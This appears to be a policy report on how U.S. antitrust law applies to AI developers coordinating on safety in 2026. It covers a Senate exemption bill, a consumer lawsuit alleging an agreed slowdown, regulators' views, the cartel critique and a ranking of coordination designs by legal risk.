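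The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect two kinds of cooperation. Companies could share information and help each other with defined risks, including weapons, attacks on infrastructure, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that make those dangers substantially more likely. They could also agree to delay or limit the development, training, use or release of AI. Before starting a joint delay, they would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

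A waiting period could fit these terms, but in court the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, and that any part of their conduct with another aim was insubstantial. The Attorney General could still ask a judge to stop an arrangement likely to increase the overall risk, for instance because a careless outsider would take the lead.

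The government would have to keep the notices secret, so a company outside the agreement might not learn that its rivals had notified the government of a restriction unless they announced it. The sponsors say the bill prohibits boycotts, but the clause that rules them out refers only to the exchange of information. Cloud companies could therefore argue that a joint refusal to supply a non-signatory was an agreement to limit AI training. They would struggle to prove that safety was their only purpose if they owned part of one of the non-signatory's rivals.

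The bill will lapse unless it passes before the present Congress ends in early January. The American Institute of Physics tracking page, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (AIP, 2026), lists only the bill's introduction on 23 July. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, by 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Schiff will then be in the majority, but the new committee chairs have so far promised mainly investigations of technology companies.

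### The consumers' suit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages, an order stopping the alleged conduct and a jury trial. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the people allegedly harmed as paid subscribers. If a court found that slower progress had made each of 20 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less, a year's damages would be $240 million, or $720 million after tripling.

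The plaintiffs allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they have no leaked emails or secret witnesses. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. According to Stan, the plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

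The suit is probably weakest on what the companies allegedly agreed to do. A court will want evidence of a shared commitment, because similar conduct by rivals is not enough. Amodei proposed several ways to slow down, but the public statements set no common limit or waiting period. Embedded evaluators, the one step that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised, do not reduce anyone's output. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it confirms private contact, but the companies may have discussed only safety standards.

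No ruling on the merits had been reported by early December. The latest step came on 27 October, when the plaintiffs asked the judge to refuse SpaceXAI's request to separate its part of the case and send it to arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). In November, Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still listed the suit among the disputes shaping antitrust law for AI. Even a weak suit could discourage companies from signing a firmer agreement, because a written contract would provide the evidence that this complaint lacks.

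### The regulators and the Accord's meetings

Current and former antitrust officials have shown little interest in an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also quotes his predecessor, Lina Khan, who argued that existing laws deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Antitrust Division, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because antitrust law does not prohibit it.

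Stanley Woodward, who runs the Division, agreed that existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern. His department is reportedly considering new guidance. One template is a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Similar guidance could cover warnings about jailbreaks and stolen models, but it would not settle whether developers may agree on release dates or the pace of research.

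Companies can also ask the Division for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement. The letter may influence a court but does not bind consumers or state governments. In July, President Trump nominated Adam Candeub to lead the Division permanently.

The White House Accord promises regular meetings, but only Congress can exempt its signatories from the Sherman Act. They can meet to discuss internal controls and auditors, as trade associations do. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that the officials' approval would not have protected the companies. Neither Trump's signature nor Ferguson's presence at the lunch would therefore protect the Accord's signatories.

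The meetings do matter as evidence. If three signatories delayed their models soon after a meeting, a plaintiff would ask what they had said there. Nvidia's attendance adds a risk because it sells chips to the other five, who should not discuss in its presence which outsiders deserve chips. An agenda, minutes, a competition lawyer in the room and an invitation to newcomers would all help.

### The cartel charge and the replies

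Critics say that pacing protects the companies that propose it. The American Conservative's essay calls the result "an AI cartel" and argues that it would greatly benefit Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller technology companies have asked whether an exemption would strengthen the largest companies.

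AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the White House Accord benefits its signatories because they already had the four kinds of control it lists. If Congress later makes these controls law, smaller companies and developers of open models will have to build them from nothing. The blog accuses the leading companies of "imposing compliance costs that only incumbents can absorb". The American Conservative adds that the evaluators Amodei favours have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. METR, the main example of these evaluators, says that it takes no money from AI companies. Such accusations would matter in court, because judges tolerate private standards only when interested companies do not control the result.

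The simplest reply is that a cartel usually helps the competitors it leaves out. When some oil producers cut output, others sell more at a higher price. Likewise, if the three founders waited 60 days and left the fourth company alone, it would gain on them. Customers would be harmed by getting better models later, which is what the consumers allege. A smaller firm suffers only if the founders also raise its costs, refuse to admit it or cut off its supplies. Critics can answer that the founders would still save money by not racing each other, and could spend it on lobbying for rules that burden newcomers.

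Defenders of legislation can point out that few start-ups would be large enough to be covered by Anthropic's framework. Critics can still object that established companies are writing the rules for the companies about to catch up with them.

Others accept the critics' concern about an exemption but still support cooperation. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If he is right, developers can begin with shared tests and warnings, and Congress can consider an exemption for agreed delays separately. The critics' case is strong against a broad exemption that the companies administer themselves, but much weaker against a published safety test that any developer can take.

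### The safest and riskiest designs

The table ranks the main designs by their likely risk under American law. The ranking assumes that the leading developers take part, so the group has market power.

| Design | Main legal problem | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own pledge or wait | None, unless rivals promise the same in return | Lowest |
| A joint request to Congress for a law | None, since the antitrust laws allow lobbying | Lowest |
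| Shared warnings about attacks and flaws | Discussion can drift into prices or release plans | Low |
| Common tests with open accession | Founders may write tests that suit them | Low to moderate |
| Benefits for members only | Outsiders may be unable to compete without them | Moderate |
| One supplier's own safety terms | The supplier may favour its own models or investments | Moderate |
| An agreed 60-day wait | A court may treat it as a limit on output | High |
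| A joint refusal to supply non-signatories | It resembles the designers' boycott | Very high |
| A compute cap divided among rivals | It resembles the quotas of an ordinary cartel | Very high |

Competition law allows companies to lobby together for a law even when they hope it will hurt a competitor. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled for railroads that had campaigned together for laws against the trucking industry. A statutory waiting period like the one Amodei proposed in November would therefore avoid the problem that a private one creates, as long as the companies did not start observing it by agreement before Congress acted.

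Signing with a shared auditor instead of with each other makes it easier for new developers to join, but it does not make an agreed pause a set of independent decisions. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named all eight. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court upheld a finding that they had conspired with each other. A court could likewise find that developers had an agreement with each other if each signed the auditor's contract because the others were signing. The contracts are less risky if they require testing and publication but let each developer decide whether to pause.

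Conditional clauses do not remove the competition law problem either, because the underlying duty is still a promise between rivals. They may make that promise easier to defend, though. A wait that shortens when a newcomer catches up has a limited effect on competition, and the founders can argue that it goes no further than is needed to address the danger.

Suppliers have more freedom when each acts separately, as browser makers and card networks do when they enforce their common rules. A cloud company could require customers to sign the auditor's text if it had not agreed with its rivals to do so. A dominant supplier could still break the law by acting alone, because federal law also prohibits unlawful monopolisation. Legal 500 reports that a new Californian ban will apply from next year. This gives suppliers another reason to treat developers they have invested in like any other customer.

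Dividing a compute cap by past use is probably the riskiest design. The founders would be agreeing on how much each may produce, and even an auction open to newcomers would leave the limit on output in place. Founders who want a cap should get legislation first. An agreed wait is less extreme, and its founders could at least submit the full text to the Antitrust Division and request a business review letter before anyone signs.
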